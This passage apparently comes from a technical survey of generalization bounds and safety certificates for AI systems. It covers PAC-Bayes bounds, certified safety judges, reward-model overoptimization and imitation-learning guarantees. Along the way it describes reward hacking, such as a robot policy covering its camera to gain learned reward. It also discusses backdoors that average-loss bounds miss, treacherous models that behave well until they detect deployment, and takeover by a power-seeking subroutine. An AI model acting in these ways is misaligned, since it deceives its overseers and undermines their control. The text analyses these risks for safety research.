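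They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers. The data are fixed in advance, and nobody selects a model based on what happened after its release. Training can therefore favor dangerous Predictors only if something it does select for, such as accuracy or coherence, happens to correlate with danger.

They formalize the idea as a symmetry under which the training process should treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a relabeling of equally probable futures. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the probability of moving up equals the Predictor's published forecast, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. Any forecast in that range makes itself correct, so a Predictor could steer the number without being inaccurate. A Predictor with the symmetry must give the same probability of moving up at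 $-3$ as of moving down at $3$. It therefore can't steer the number toward 5 from both sides, but it can still steer it toward 0, because the symmetry maps 0 to itself.

This is a good reason to prefer such training to ordinary reinforcement learning, which selects directly for consequences, but it is a weaker reason to believe a particular value of $C_{\text{bad}}$. Training changes the makeup of a band for many reasons unrelated to consequences. In the digit experiment by Mingard and colleagues, the functions that were not found by both methods were about 57 times as probable among trained networks as among random networks that fit the data. Those functions weren't dangerous, and a far rarer set could have a much larger or smaller ratio. The main question is whether the features that produce very low loss also tend to produce the machinery of an agent with goals. Bengio and colleagues count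 such a hidden agent among the dangerous Predictors, so the theorem covers it, but only through the two unknown numbers.

### Harms outside the theorem and ways to test it

The theorem is about harm that a Predictor's errors combine to let through. It doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, including those due to too little data or computation. If a Predictor wrongly judges a dam to be sound and people die because the operators believed it, the harm required no coordinated pattern of errors, so the argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ fails. The definition of danger also depends on the posterior, not the true state of the world, so a Predictor that overlooks a hazard counts as safe if the data contain no sign of it. Misuse, adversarial questions, agents built on top of the Predictor and interactions among several Predictors are also left for other work.

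Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could try to refute their expectations by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is large, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is small. If a million independent samples from a band include no dangerous Predictor, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that the dangerous share is below about three in a million. Lowering that bound to $10^{-12}$ would take about three trillion samples. The samples would also have to be random networks that happen to have the low loss in question, and random initialization almost never produces one. The paper suggests methods from statistical physics and the noisy sampling used to estimate learning coefficients. It adds that such probes can refute a small value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ but can't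 certify one without a further argument about structure.

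## When a finite-sample bound is too loose to use

The safety theorem by Bengio and colleagues holds at every training step, but nobody knows its two constants. In contrast, anyone with the trained model and its training error can calculate a PAC bound, without taking anything to infinity. For a large neural network, however, the textbook versions usually give an upper limit on the error rate that is above 100%. Researchers have found tighter bounds, mostly by compressing the model or narrowing what the bound covers.

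### The Occam bound

Let $R(h)$ be the error rate of a model $h$ on new examples, and $\hat R(h)$ its error rate on $n$ independent training examples. If somebody picked $h$ before seeing the examples, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality applies:

$$P\big(R(h)-\hat R(h) > \varepsilon\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Training breaks this condition, because it picks $h$ for doing well on these very examples. The way around this is to make the inequality hold for every possible model at once. Write each model as a string of bits, in a code where no model's string is the beginning of another's, and let $K(h)$ be the length of the string. Then allow the inequality for $h$ to fail with probability $2^{-K(h)}\delta$. In such a code the numbers $2^{-K(h)}$ add up to at most 1, so the probability of a failure for any model at all is at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal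 to $2^{-K(h)}\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the Occam bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(h) - \hat R(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Solomonoff's prior weights programs in the same way, but here any code works if the designer fixes it before seeing the data. The derivation also doesn't depend on how training works, so the bound covers gradient descent without a proof that gradient descent behaves like Bayesian sampling.

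A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes, to describe. With a billion independent documents, the bound on the gap is about 6.2, which is vacuous because two error rates can't differ by more than 1. Getting the bound down to 0.1 would take 3.9 trillion independent documents, or a description of at most 3.6 megabytes with the original billion. The confidence level hardly matters at this size, since lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a billion adds only 18 to a numerator of 78 billion.

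### PAC-Bayes and randomized networks

Sixteen bits per parameter is a high price if the network would work about as well with slightly different values. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, charge only for the precision that the network needs. The designer fixes a distribution $P$ over models in advance, the prior, and training produces another distribution $Q$. People call $Q$ the posterior even when nobody obtained it by Bayes' rule. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$ at once,

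$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}R(h) \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model and $P(h)=2^{-K(h)}$, the KL divergence is $K(h)\ln 2$, which gives the Occam bound with a slightly larger logarithm. But suppose one weight has a standard normal prior and the network works well whenever that weight is within about 0.1 of 0.5. A normal posterior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 adds 2.8 bits to the divergence instead of 16. A weight that has no effect can keep its prior distribution and adds nothing. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability $v$, the divergence is $\ln(1/v)$, the same volume term as in the finite-sample bound for Bayesian learners.

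In exchange, the bound covers only a randomized predictor, which draws its network from $Q$, and not the single network that a developer would normally deploy.

### From random labels to compressed language models

In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed why the older bounds were so loose. They trained ordinary networks on standard image datasets with random labels, and the networks learned the training labels anyway. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. A bound that depends only on what an architecture can fit must therefore allow for a nearly maximal gap between training and test error, even when the labels are real.

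Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed a useful PAC-Bayes bound the following year. They trained a network with about 470,000 parameters to sort handwritten digits into two groups, using 55,000 images, and then adjusted a normal distribution over its weights to minimize the bound. The resulting upper bound on the randomized network's error was 16.1%, while its measured test error was 3.4%. The KL divergence between the weight distribution and the prior was about 7,400 bits, or less than a sixtieth of a bit per parameter.

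In an experiment published in 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, and it did well on new points. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The resulting dataset was as typical of the source as the original, yet the network got nearly all of it wrong. A bound that covers every pairing of a typical dataset with a network trained on any typical dataset must cover this one too. It must therefore allow a large gap between error on the dataset and error on new points, which makes it nearly vacuous. They proved this for a linear classifier. A tight bound of this kind may therefore not exist for an unmodified network, whatever measure of complexity it uses.

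In 2023, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by training models the size of GPT-2 in a form that compresses well. The bounds were on next-token log loss, which has no upper limit, so they capped it by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into every prediction. In 2024 they extended the bounds to models as large as LLaMA 2 by counting each token, rather than each document, as a data point.

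Counting 2 trillion tokens instead of a billion documents lowers the gap for the 14-gigabyte model from 6.2 to 0.14 without any compression. Tokens in a document depend on one another, but a version of Hoeffding's inequality for sequences allows for this dependence. The conclusion is weaker, though, because the bound covers only newly sampled next tokens in contexts that already appear in the training data, and a new document supplies new contexts.

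Marc Finzi and colleagues refined this approach in 2025 for models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common recommendation for making the best use of a fixed amount of compute. If such a model needs 4 bits per parameter, the Occam bound gives a gap of 0.26 times the range of the loss, whatever the model's size. Finzi and colleagues replaced the range with a term that depends mostly on how much the loss varies. Larger models have less variable losses and tolerate rounding better, so the new bound is tighter for them. The team evaluated it on rounded versions of the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, again for next-token log loss in contexts from the training data.

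Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, object that the compressed model isn't the one people use. Unless the relationship between the two models is controlled, a tight bound for one may not tell us anything about the other. Their objection is fair when a model is compressed only to compute a bound, but a developer could deploy the compressed model, and the bound would then apply to the model in use.

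### Charging only for the update

Most developers start from an existing model and adapt it. If the existing model doesn't depend on the new training examples, the designer can build it into the code, and then only the change has to be encoded. The standard method for small changes is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. A more extreme version, TinyLoRA, learns only a few numbers per layer and multiplies fixed random matrices by them.

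Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to training in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones. They first train a teacher with ordinary LoRA, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model. They then train a TinyLoRA student on the teacher's token-by-token probabilities and round each learned number to one of five values. The student keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its update is on average 14,796 times more compressible. The bound loosens with the length of the student's description, not the teacher's, so the teacher's training can search as widely as needed.

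Language models sample their tokens, which adds a second source of randomness. Zhu and colleagues handle it by adding random noise to every token's score and always picking the token with the highest result. If the noise comes from the right distribution, each token is still chosen with its usual probability. The answer is then a fixed function of the model, the prompt and the noise, and neither the prompt nor the noise depends on the model. The Occam argument therefore works as before, apart from a small extra factor.

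For instance, an update of 6,000 bits would lower the guaranteed accuracy by 7.6 percentage points with the 456,285 mathematics problems, and by 3.2 points with the 2.5 million database queries. Estimating the training accuracy from a sample of 4,096 problems lowers it by another 2.2 points. The actual guarantees, at 95% confidence, are 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They are also 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy, so if the premises hold, training taught the student something that carries over to new problems.

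Part of what the model learned may be the answer format. The general-knowledge tests count an answer only if it appears in a particular box, and the database task also has strict formatting rules. A model that produced correct answers in the wrong format would score badly, and a few bits of information could fix that. The independence premise also needs checking, because the general-knowledge problems include well-known public tests that may have been in a recent model's pretraining data.

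Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify models that decide whether another model's answer is safe. They adapt five existing safety judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and compress the adaptations heavily. In one configuration with 32 layers, each layer has one learned 2-bit number and all layers share one 16-bit scale, so the whole adaptation takes 80 bits. The bound applies to the compressed judge as deployed, without randomization. It limits either the share of wrong verdicts or the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between the judge's probability and the correct label.

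Under the Occam formula at 95% confidence, an 80-bit description adds 19 percentage points to the error bound on the paper's smallest dataset, which has 792 examples, and 1 point on its largest, BeaverTails, which has 300,567. The paper uses a different formula that is tighter when training errors are rare. An ordinary LoRA adaptation takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits on BeaverTails, and its bound is vacuous in every test.

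On BeaverTails, the best certificates limit the error rate to between 16.9% and 22.6%, depending on the judge. Because each compressed judge has such a short description, almost all of that is training error, so the bound is tight even though the judges get a large share of their verdicts wrong. Their test errors are also 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than those of judges that use ordinary LoRA, for which the method can't guarantee anything.

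Lamb and colleagues conclude that a certificate's tightness depends more on the complexity of the adaptation than on the size of the judge. Ordering by description length matched the order of the certificates in 39 of 40 cases. Much of this follows from the formula, which includes the description length but not the size of the frozen model. The match isn't evidence that shorter adaptations make better judges.

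A prompt can also be a short description. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) leave the language model unchanged and search for a prompt that makes Gemini 2.0 Flash recognize hate speech in online comments. Their prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text after a sentence describing the task. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a log-probability of $-17.4$ and the best bound, an error rate of at most 46.8% with 90% confidence. Its measured test error was 11.2%. A much longer prompt made fewer training errors, but its log-probability was $-83.3$ and its bound was 163%.

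For a yes-or-no question, an error bound of 46.8% is barely better than tossing a coin. Madras and colleagues concede that the bound isn't low enough to be useful on its own, and point out that they had only 150 to 300 examples. The prompt they found by minimizing the bound had a lower test error than the one they found by maximizing accuracy (11.2% against 14.1%), though the confidence intervals overlap.

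### Certificates for the original network

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify a network without changing it, by comparing it with a simpler surrogate. If the original network $f$ is wrong about an image, then either the surrogate $g$ is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

$$R(f) \le R(g) + P(f \text{ and } g \text{ disagree}).$$

An ordinary bound limits the first term. Measuring the second requires only unlabeled images that neither network trained on, because we can see whether two networks disagree without knowing which is right.

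Their target network has a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The bounds on its error range from 17% to 82%, depending on the surrogate, at 99% confidence. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, gives about $4\times10^{21}$ percent for the same network. The results for language models are mixed. When GPT-2 sorts product reviews, its measured loss is 0.010, while the bound is 0.152 and the maximum possible loss is 0.18.

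More data would not remove all of the slack. One surrogate has an error rate of 14.95% and a description of about 30 bytes. The rate at which two networks disagree must be at least the difference between their error rates, which is 9.1 percentage points here. The right side of the inequality is therefore at least 24%, even with unlimited data, because the method counts many images against $f$ that $f$ gets right and the surrogate gets wrong. The method gives a tight result only if the surrogate is nearly as good as the original, in which case one could deploy the surrogate.

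Than and Phan claim bounds for 30 unmodified image classifiers with up to 645 million parameters. They divide the space of images into 200 regions, and each bound is the training error plus a term that depends on how many training images fall into each region. With their best division, the formula gives the same term for all 30 networks, but the reported bounds exceed the training error by 26.5 percentage points for 21 of them and by 17.4 to 31.6 points for the other nine. One network with a training error of 3.5% and a test error of 20.3% gets a bound of 30.0%.

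These numbers can't be guarantees, because the added term doesn't depend on the network. A lookup table could return the correct label for every training image and a wrong label for every other image. Its training error would be zero, so the formula would limit its error on new images to 26.5%, but it would mislabel practically all of them. The theorem explicitly allows the model to depend on the training data, so this table is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. A valid bound has to account for how much the model could have fit to its training set, whether through description length, KL divergence or a restriction on the training algorithm.

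### Comparison with a held-out test

The simplest finite-sample bound comes from testing the finished model on labeled examples that the developer set aside. Because the model doesn't depend on those examples, Hoeffding's inequality applies without a complexity term. For a network that misclassifies 5.84% of 10,000 test images, it gives an upper limit of 7.4% on the true error rate with 99% confidence. The network can be any size and doesn't need to be compressed. If the developer tests 1,000 versions and keeps the best one, the bound has to include 10 bits for that choice, which widens the margin from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

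The results of Bazinet and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained their best surrogate for CIFAR-10 on a random subset of the training images, so the remaining images served as a test set.

Lamb and colleagues answer that labeled safety data are scarce and that developers would rather train on all of them. With 792 examples, setting aside a fifth leaves 158 for the test and gives a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence, which is still better than the 19 points the Occam formula gives for 80 bits. Their own formula narrows the difference for a judge with few training errors, and the held-out test does leave less data for training. Their stronger reason for studying such bounds is scientific, since a bound that depends on compression partly explains why a network generalizes, whereas a test shows only that it does.

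### Average loss and rare failures

Each of these guarantees limits an average, whether it comes from training data or from a test. An average is the right quantity to limit in Christiano's low-stakes case, but not when a single failure does lasting harm.

Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.0003. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000, which allows about 300,000 failures over a billion uses. No other method can get a lower limit from the same test results alone, because a model with that failure rate would pass all the tests one time in twenty. Hoeffding's inequality gives a much looser limit of 1.2%, or 12 million failures.

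To bring the limit down to one in a billion, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure. Training data don't offer a shortcut. For a model with no training errors, the Occam argument gives the sharper bound

$$R(h) \le \frac{K(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

which is the formula behind the earlier example of 1,000 switches. To certify a failure rate of one in a million for an update of 6,000 bits, one needs 4.2 billion training examples and not a single error on them.

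The average error also may not show where the failures are. A judge certified to have an error rate of at most 17% could still be wrong about every message in a category that makes up 17% of the traffic. If only 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that approves everything is wrong just 1% of the time. Brier loss has the same problem, since a judge that always gives a 1% probability of harm has a loss of only 0.0099.

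For the same reason, no bound on average loss can detect a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular phrase triggers. If prompts with the phrase make up one in a billion of the certified distribution, the backdoor changes the error rate by at most one in a billion, but someone who knows the phrase can use it every time. A short description of the update doesn't help either, because the 80 bits describe only what changed and don't count anything already in the frozen model.

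Finally, the average is over a stated distribution. The certificates of Lamb and colleagues require that the supervised model, its system prompt, its sampling settings and the users' prompts all stay the same after certification. They describe any change as a distribution shift that their work doesn't cover. Updating the supervised model, or training it to get past the judge, therefore requires a new certificate. For a known shift, Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting labeled examples from the new source. If nobody used those examples to choose the model, the bound no longer needs a complexity term and reduces to the held-out test.

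### PAC-Bayes in arguments about alignment

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis on trustworthy AI, presents a PAC-Bayes bound for LoRA under the heading "The Safety Certificate". Guo reports non-vacuous per-token bounds for adapted versions of Llama 2, on a scale where guessing uniformly among all tokens scores 1. A value below 1 means that the model predicts text better than blind guessing. Such a model can still give dangerous advice, so the heading overstates what a bound of this type can show.

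*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses a PAC-Bayes bound as the upper end of an "Alignment Performance Interval", meant to enclose the true risk of a model that learns from human feedback. Cao treats the person giving feedback as a communication channel. The target $U$ is what the person really wants, and the feedback $Y$ carries at most $C$ units of information about it, given the context. The capacity $C$ is intended to control both ends of the interval.

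At the upper end, Cao proves that the expected KL divergence after $m$ pieces of feedback is at most $mC$ plus some further terms. The PAC-Bayes formula divides the KL divergence by $2m$, so if we insert this limit, $m$ cancels. The gap between training loss and true loss is then at most about

$$\sqrt{C/2},$$

even before we add the other terms. If each piece of feedback carries one bit, or 0.69 in natural units, the value is 0.59, and at 2.9 bits it reaches 1 and the bound is vacuous. More feedback doesn't improve it. Cao also notes that the limit on the KL divergence holds only on average over datasets, and suggests getting a high-probability version from Markov's inequality. For 95% confidence this multiplies the limit by 20, which raises the gap for one bit from 0.59 to 2.6.

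A trained model's actual KL divergence could be far smaller than $mC$, in which case the bound might be tight. Checking this requires computing the divergence for that model, as Zhu and colleagues did for theirs, and once it is computed, the estimate from channel capacity is unnecessary. The main text of *The Alignment Bottleneck* does not include a computed KL divergence.

The lower end of the interval doesn't depend on the amount of data, and Cao infers that more labels alone can't push the risk below it. If there are about a million possible targets, a wrong guess has a loss of 1, and the feedback carries one bit, the formula gives a risk of at least 0.9. In this setup, however, the system has to guess a new target from a single piece of feedback. If a person's values stay the same over 100 questions, the answers can carry up to 100 bits about those values, and 20 bits are enough to pick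 out one target in a million. The result does limit how well a system can guess what someone wants from one remark, but it is a much weaker limit on learning stable values from many remarks.

The two ends also concern different losses unless special conditions hold, as Cao acknowledges. The PAC-Bayes end bounds the observed loss, which measures how well the model does according to the feedback. Bounding the true loss this way requires a further assumption that links the feedback to what people want. If raters systematically prefer flattering answers, a model that flatters them can have a low observed loss and a tight bound.

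## Accurate imitators and reward models under optimization

A bound on average error applies to new examples only if they come from the same source as the old ones. Developers often change the source themselves when they build a policy on an accurate model of what people want or do, either by training another system to score well under the model or by letting the model act. Inferring that the policy is safe because the model is accurate requires assuming that the model is also accurate in the situations the policy reaches. Optimization makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because optimizing a policy for high predicted reward also pushes it toward situations where the prediction is too high.

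### Estimating a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains a language model to get high predicted reward. The standard assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}},$$

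where $r$ is the person's true reward function. If the rewards differ by 1, the better answer wins 73% of the time. If they differ by 10, it loses about once in 22,000 comparisons. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the reward function that gives the observed choices the highest probability.

If the assumption holds and the comparisons link all the answers, this estimate of the reward differences is consistent. But if nobody compares the answers in one group with those in another, the gap between the groups can't be estimated, however much data there is. If one answer wins every time, the likelihood keeps rising as its estimated reward goes to infinity, so there is no finite estimate. When two answers have a true reward gap of 10, the better one wins every time in 96% of datasets with 1,000 comparisons of the two. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency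 of the MLE*, study such lopsided and incomplete comparisons and derive error bounds that depend on which items people compare.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives a finite-sample bound for rewards between 0 and 1 and a class of $N$ candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It states that, with probability $1-\delta$, the squared errors in the estimated reward differences sum to at most $2e\log(N/\delta)$ over all comparisons in the data. The last step of the proof drops a square, so the constant $2e$ should be $4e^2$, or about 30. For reward functions with 10,000-bit descriptions and $\delta=0.01$, the corrected total is about 205,000. Over 100 million comparisons, that is an average squared error of 0.002, which is small. But the bound also permits an error of 1, the whole range of the reward, on 205,000 of the comparisons.

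### Low error and high regret

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that such concentrated errors can ruin a policy. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The root-mean-square error in reward differences, averaged over the comparisons in the data, is then at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

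with probability $1-\delta$, so it goes to zero as $n$ grows. Yet for some problems, the policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1.

The difficulty comes from answers that the data hardly cover. Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, and answers B and C have a true reward of 0. People compare A with B a million times, but they compare A with C only once. C wins that comparison with probability 27%. If it does, and the developer restricts rewards to between 0 and 3, the maximum-likelihood estimates are about 1 for A, 0 for B and 3, the highest value allowed, for C. The mean squared error over the data is only 0.000009, but a policy that maximizes the estimated reward always answers C and gets 1 less true reward than it would by answering A, and more comparisons of A with B don't change this.

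Zhu, Jordan and Jiao recommend pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of answers that are rare in the data. C then scores below A. If the data cover the best policy well enough, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

In the example, C's share of the data shrinks as $n$ grows. With a fixed distribution of data, low error does eventually give low regret. Suppose every situation that a policy can reach makes up at least a share $p$ of the data, and the reward model's mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$. Its error in any one situation is then at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. A policy that is optimal under the learned reward therefore has an average regret of at most

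$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{\sqrt p},$$

which goes to zero with $\varepsilon$. But for any fixed $\varepsilon$, some data distributions include a situation with a share below $\varepsilon^2$, and there the reward model can be completely wrong.

For instance, suppose a household robot's camera is covered in one out of ten million training steps, and the reward model gives those steps a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0. The reward model is right about every other step, so its mean squared error is $10^{-7}$. If tidying the house earns 0.9 per step, a policy that maximizes the learned reward will cover the camera and leave it covered, for a regret of 0.9 per step. The formula guarantees a regret below 0.1 only if the mean squared error is below $2.5\times10^{-10}$.

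The requirement can't be met in practice for language. There are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, so some answers have a share of at most $10^{-470}$. The limit result still holds, but the bound guarantees nothing at any error that a developer could measure. It is also a worst case, since a reward model that generalizes well can be right about answers it has never seen. In experiments published in 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that as training against a learned reward continued, the true reward first rose and then fell.

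The usual protection is to penalize the new policy $\pi$ in proportion to its KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ from a base policy $\beta$. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the optimal policy is then the base policy reweighted by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, as in the first section's example of a rare answer. With rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than $e^{1/\lambda}$ times as likely as it was under the base policy. At $\lambda=1$, an answer with a probability of one in ten million stays below three in ten million. At $\lambda=0.05$, the value in that example, it can become almost certain if the reward model wrongly favors it. The protection therefore depends on the strength of the penalty and on how rarely the base policy, which for a language model is an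 imitator of human text, does anything harmful.

### When an imitator acts on its own

An imitator's errors can also take it to situations that are missing from its data. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if an imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per action in situations its demonstrator visits, its total errors over $T$ steps can be of order $T^2\varepsilon$, because one mistake can lead to errors at every later step. With one error per 10,000 actions and a task of 1,000 steps, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 100. A different training method reduces the order to $T\varepsilon$, or 0.1 in this example, in environments where the imitator can approximately recover from mistakes.

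*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) bounds the divergence between an expert's and an imitator's distributions over whole trajectories in finite environments. With 1,000 states, ten actions, tasks of 100 steps and 99% confidence, its bound on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{expert}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ is 8.1 after a billion demonstrations and 0.013 after a trillion. The second figure is informative because it means the imitator has at most a 1.3% chance of doing anything during a task that the expert would never do. But this assumes that every task starts afresh in the same environment.

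Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, remove the restarts. Their imitator starts with a countable set of models of the human demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and keeps learning while it acts. At each step it selects the models with the most posterior weight, with a parameter $\alpha$ controlling how many. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the human with the remaining probability. For example, if one model gives the only two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator takes the first action with probability 60%, takes the second with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%.

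Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model. With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model is always among those considered, and the imitator then never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the human would. When we include the cases where it asks the human, each action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the human, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking. If the probabilities of asking add up to at most 5 over the whole deployment, no event can be more than $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as under the human.

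What Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove about asking is weaker. With $|\mathcal A|$ possible actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t \theta_t^3 \;\le\; |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

This is a finite-sample bound with explicit constants. With two actions, a prior weight of 1/2 on the truth, and $\alpha=0.005$, the right side is 960 million, which would allow the imitator to ask on 10% of steps for 960 billion steps. The paper's main theorem uses this bound to limit how likely any event can become. With the same favorable numbers and 1,000 steps, it rules something out only for events whose probability under the human is below about $10^{-42{,}800}$. Since $1+\theta$ is at most 2, the cruder limit of $2^t$ over $t$ steps is tighter until about three billion steps.

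The algorithm does much better in the paper's toy example than the theorem's bound guarantees. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, and a client leaves if the recommendations give strong evidence of coming from the wrong distribution. The imitator considers 531,441 models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the agent an average of 487 times, about 4% of the requests for a recommendation, and no client left. With equal prior weights, the bound on the sum of $\theta^3$ is about $2\times10^{50}$. The example supports the design, but the theorem's constants can't explain why it worked.

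### The dispute over realizability

The theorem assumes that the true demonstrator is among the imitator's models. The paper concedes that this is infeasible in many contexts, and its critics disagreed about how much that matters. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen (2021) offered the result as a way to limit the damage when training selects a model that pursues its own goals. In the comments, Paul Christiano asked how often the imitator would have to consult the human.

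His hard case for *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* has $N$ models of a human, only one of them right, and $N$ decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one unknown decision, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At every other decision, exactly one wrong model fails to predict the right action. The imitator cannot distinguish these decisions, so it has to query the human every time. The number of queries grows like one over the true model's prior weight. If the true model takes 100 bits to describe, that is about $10^{30}$ queries.

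Cohen agreed about the worst case but found it preposterous as a picture of reality. He expected most wrong models to mispredict ordinary observations, so that each answer would at first eliminate a large share of them. After that, the number of questions would depend on the weight of treacherous models relative to the true one. Kosoy sketched an algorithm with this property for deterministic humans. If harmful models have a total prior weight of at most $\epsilon$ and the true model has at least $\delta$, it asks roughly

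$$\log\frac1\epsilon + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

times. For $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$ this is about 1,000 questions. Christiano accepted the count but gave significant probability to a ratio $\epsilon/\delta$ of $2^{100}$ or more, which is also the concern in the malign-prior argument. Cohen thought that a treacherous model should take more bits than an honest one, because it has to work out the truth and then also decide when to deviate. Christiano replied that a subroutine isn't always simpler than the program that contains it.

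Evan Hubinger first objected that the theorem assumed the problem away, but withdrew this after Rohin Shah explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which could select a harmful model. He still objected that gradient descent finds one network, whereas the theorem relies on keeping many models and acting only when they agree. Kosoy suggested training several networks from different starting points, or training on synthetic environments drawn from the same prior as the real one. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to make similar errors, and that a capable model could tell deployment from training. For example, it could behave well until it saw the factors of a large number that nobody can yet factor. Kosoy pointed out that this is impossible if deployment really is drawn from the training prior, and Hubinger agreed that the difficulty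 lay in that assumption.

Because the imitator uses the lowest probability any network assigns to an action, one cautious network is enough to block a harmful one, even if no network is exactly right. But as Hubinger's point about similar errors suggests, extra networks add little protection if they make the same mistakes, just as a single flaw could cause all the misjudgments in the example by Bengio and colleagues. The networks would then all approve the harmful action, and the system wouldn't ask for help because they agree. A developer could therefore do without full realizability, but would need evidence that the networks don't share dangerous errors.

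### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue without relying on the theorem that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be easy to distinguish from a human, whereas an advanced imitator should be hard to distinguish from one. They then reply to six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve a subroutine that hijacks the imitator.

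One of the six, which Cohen and Hutter attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires deciding what to think about, and that a subroutine making these decisions in order to predict accurately could seek control over humanity to get more resources. They answer that the subroutine's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation. A model in which those choices affect only the computation explains all past experience and is simpler than one that also describes how the choices could change the world. The subroutine would therefore have no reason to think it could take control. They answer the malign-prior argument by contending that it is simpler to suppose the data come from some distribution over worlds than to suppose intelligent beings are broadcasting samples from that distribution.

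These replies are plausible, but they rely on judgments about which hypotheses are simpler, and a different programming language could change those judgments. The main argument also assumes that the imitator stays accurate in whatever situations it creates. The argument's strength is that ordinary imitation doesn't select for errors that lead to a takeover, so such errors would have to arise by accident or through an unwanted subroutine. An imitator can still do harm short of extinction, and the argument doesn't cover a system that developers later train for reward.

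### How a small KL budget can buy simple behavior

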